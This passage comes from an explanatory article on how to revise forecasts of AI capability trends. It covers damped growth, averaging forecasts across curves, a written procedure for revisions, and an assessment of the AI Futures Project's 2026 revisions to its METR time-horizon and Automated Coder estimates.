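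In practice the forecaster must use the estimate W in place of d². Noise inflates W, and searching for the break date inflates it further, so the new trend tends to get too much weight. Boot and Pick find that this average is less accurate than the full-series forecast when the break is small, although it beats the post-break forecast over a wide range of break sizes.

Damping suits a forecaster who accepts that growth has sped up but doubts that it will last. Instead of letting all growth fade, as an ordinary damped trend does, the forecaster can damp only the extra growth. METR's doubling times of 131 and 89 days correspond to 0.70 and 1.03 doublings a quarter, a difference of 0.33. If this extra growth shrinks by a fifth each quarter, it adds

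0.33 · (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴) = 0.79 doublings

in the first year. The horizon then grows about 12-fold, compared with 6.9-fold at the slower rate and 17-fold at the faster one. In the long run the extra growth adds 1.3 doublings in total, so the series keeps a permanent lead but returns to its old pace. The rate of fading is a judgement about causes, such as how long the gains from reasoning training will continue.

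#### Averaging different curves

The forecaster can also average the forecasts of several curves instead of choosing one. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review more than fifty years of research on combining forecasts in *Forecast combinations* and conclude that simple averages are hard to beat. In the M4 competition, an equal-weight average came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple methods came sixth overall.

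In theory, unequal weights should do better. For two unbiased forecasts whose errors have variances s₁² and s₂² and covariance c, the best weight on the first is

(s₂² − c) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2c)

Giving the more accurate forecast more weight is often only slightly better than weighting both equally. If the errors are unrelated and the second forecast's typical error is 50% larger, the best weight on the first is 69%, which lowers the squared error by only 15% compared with equal weights. Error in estimating the weights can easily cancel that gain.

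Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, measured this effect in a simulation that combined two forecasts. One used the predictor that actually drove the series, and the other used a historical average. When the signal-to-noise ratio (movement due to the predictor relative to random error) was below about 0.35, weights estimated by regression produced less accurate forecasts than equal weights. Each simulated series had 100 observations, far more than a frontier series has.

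The figure of 0.35 is not a general threshold. In the same simulation, AFTER, a different weighting method that aims to match the best single forecast, did about as well as equal weights or better. It did worse than equal weights in a second simulation, where each forecast used half of the relevant information. Qian and colleagues also tested series with two breaks. When they estimated the weights from only the latest 20 observations, AFTER's squared error was 5% lower than that of equal weights, while the regression's was 64% higher. A forecaster with a dozen data points has little basis for estimating weights by regression.

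For November 2027, for example, the refitted straight line gives an ECI of 186 and the quadratic gives 199, so their average is 192.5. If one of the curves is exactly right, the average misses by 6.5 points, a squared error of 42, and the wrong curve misses by 13 points, a squared error of 169. Choosing a curve that the forecaster believes has probability p of being right therefore gives an expected squared error of 169·(1 − p). This is less than 42 only when p is above 75%, so a forecaster who is less sure than that should average the two forecasts.

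The average also needs its own interval. Suppose each curve's forecast has a standard error of four points. With equal weights, the combined standard deviation is

√(4² + 6.5²) = 7.6 points

because it must include the disagreement between the curves. Simply averaging the limits of the two intervals would leave this out.

Averaging forecasts helps less when they share errors. Both curves here use the same 15 scores, so an error in the newest score pushes both in the same direction. Wang and colleagues warn that combining forecasts is unlikely to help when they all use similar methods on much the same data. The average also can't forecast a slowdown if none of its curves allows one.

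Forecasters can average the growth rates from METR's three windows in the same way. The rates are 1.86, 2.79 and 4.12 doublings a year, and their average is 2.92, which is a doubling time of 125 days. Averaging the doubling times instead would give 139 days, which means slower growth. Models released since 2024 are in all three windows, so this average gives them extra weight, much as exponential smoothing does.

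### A written procedure

Any of these options can justify a change that the forecaster already wants to make. Written rules, fixed before the next result arrives, reduce that freedom. One possible version is this:

1. **Record the current forecast.** Write down the curve, the version of the data, the size of the noise and the forecasts for several fixed dates.
2. **Set the triggers.** Specify what will start a review, such as a CUSUM threshold. If the provider changes its tests or scoring, refit the whole series on the new version before looking for a break.
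3. **Set a minimum number of new points.** Require at least three new frontier models, preferably from different developers, before changing the slope, and four to six before fitting a new line to recent data alone.
4. **Choose a second series.** It should have different sources of error, and the forecaster should state in advance what it would show if the break is real.
5. **Compare the costs of the two errors.** Use them to decide how probable a break must be before anyone acts on it.
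6. **Choose the smallest adequate change.** Keep the curve if the trigger has not been met. Adjust or average if it has been met but the evidence is still thin. Replace the curve only if there are enough points, the second series agrees, and the new curve would forecast better at the dates that matter.
7. **Keep the old forecast.** Score it alongside the new one as results arrive.

The minimum number of points keeps a single surprise from changing the model. Similarly, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) treats the much better than expected performance of Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 as only a small reason to change the forecast, since some models will make large jumps. The case for changing it became stronger when Opus 4.6 also did better than expected. These surprises are still weaker evidence than independent ones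 would be, because a forecast that starts too low will produce several in a row even if growth has not changed.

The costs in the fifth step give a probability threshold. Suppose acting on a false alarm costs F and failing to act on a real break costs M. Acting is cheaper on average when the probability of a break exceeds

F / (F + M)

If missing a break is four times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are justified once the probability of a break reaches 20%. A government could then start preparing for faster growth while its best forecast stays close to the old trend. Keeping the forecast separate from the precautions means the forecaster doesn't need to exaggerate growth to be safe.

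Comparing old forecasts with outcomes shows whether revisions help. A forecaster is reacting to noise if the old forecasts keep beating their replacements, and reacting too slowly if outcomes keep falling on the same side of the forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reports that forecasts made a month earlier already seem much too conservative. Those forecasts started from Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours and the trend from 2019 to 2025, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, although the lower limit of that estimate was five hours, which would have fitted the old forecast well.

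### AI Futures' revision of April 2026

The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, describes a real revision to compare with these rules. Two of the group's members shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of METR's horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo went from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5.

They gave three reasons: METR's new tasks showed a faster trend, newly tested models had continued the fast growth seen since 2024, and they had analysed the existing data further. Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

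The group planned quarterly reviews but gave no numerical trigger for a revision. A schedule keeps forecasters from reacting to every release, but it doesn't limit how strongly they react. The revision did meet a minimum of three new models, since Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had come out, each from a different company.

However, new models may not have been the main cause of the revision. METR's change of tasks had cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3. These figures nearly match the group's estimates before and after the revision, so the change of tasks alone could account for almost all of it. In that case, the revision would be a reasonable correction to the measurements, not evidence of a new acceleration.

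The group cited revenue as a second series. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release, and Anthropic's total revenue had continued to grow tenfold a year. This supports the view that fast progress was continuing, but total revenue stayed on its existing trend, so it is not evidence of a break. The ECI also shows no clear second break after September 2024.

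Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change has a weaker basis than the new doubling time because it relies on one model, which also contributed to the trend estimate, so the same surprise counts twice. Cutting the requirement to a third removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months if the doubling time stays at four months.

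The new doubling times have held up so far. METR's later fit gives a doubling time of about 129 days (4.2 months), which is between the two forecasters' estimates. This is only a weak test, because most of the data behind that fit were already available in April.

In August the group moved from one model towards an average. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that people disagree strongly about whether growth will speed up. The group therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers, and each forecaster assigned weights to the three. The group gave the most weight to the programming speed-up, for which the level needed to reach an Automated Coder is less uncertain, although time horizons are easier to measure.

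All three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters. The group acknowledges that existing views may have influenced its members' choice of inputs, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

The AI Futures Project keeps a better record than most forecasters. It publishes charts of its past forecasts and compares events with the predictions in *AI 2027*. In April it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70% to 90%. But the August comparison left out some older predictions, so part of the rise may come from that omission. The group also clarified in August that its forecast dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, which some of its forecasters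 had not assumed before. A fair comparison of old and new forecasts therefore requires a record of the definitions and conditions behind each date.
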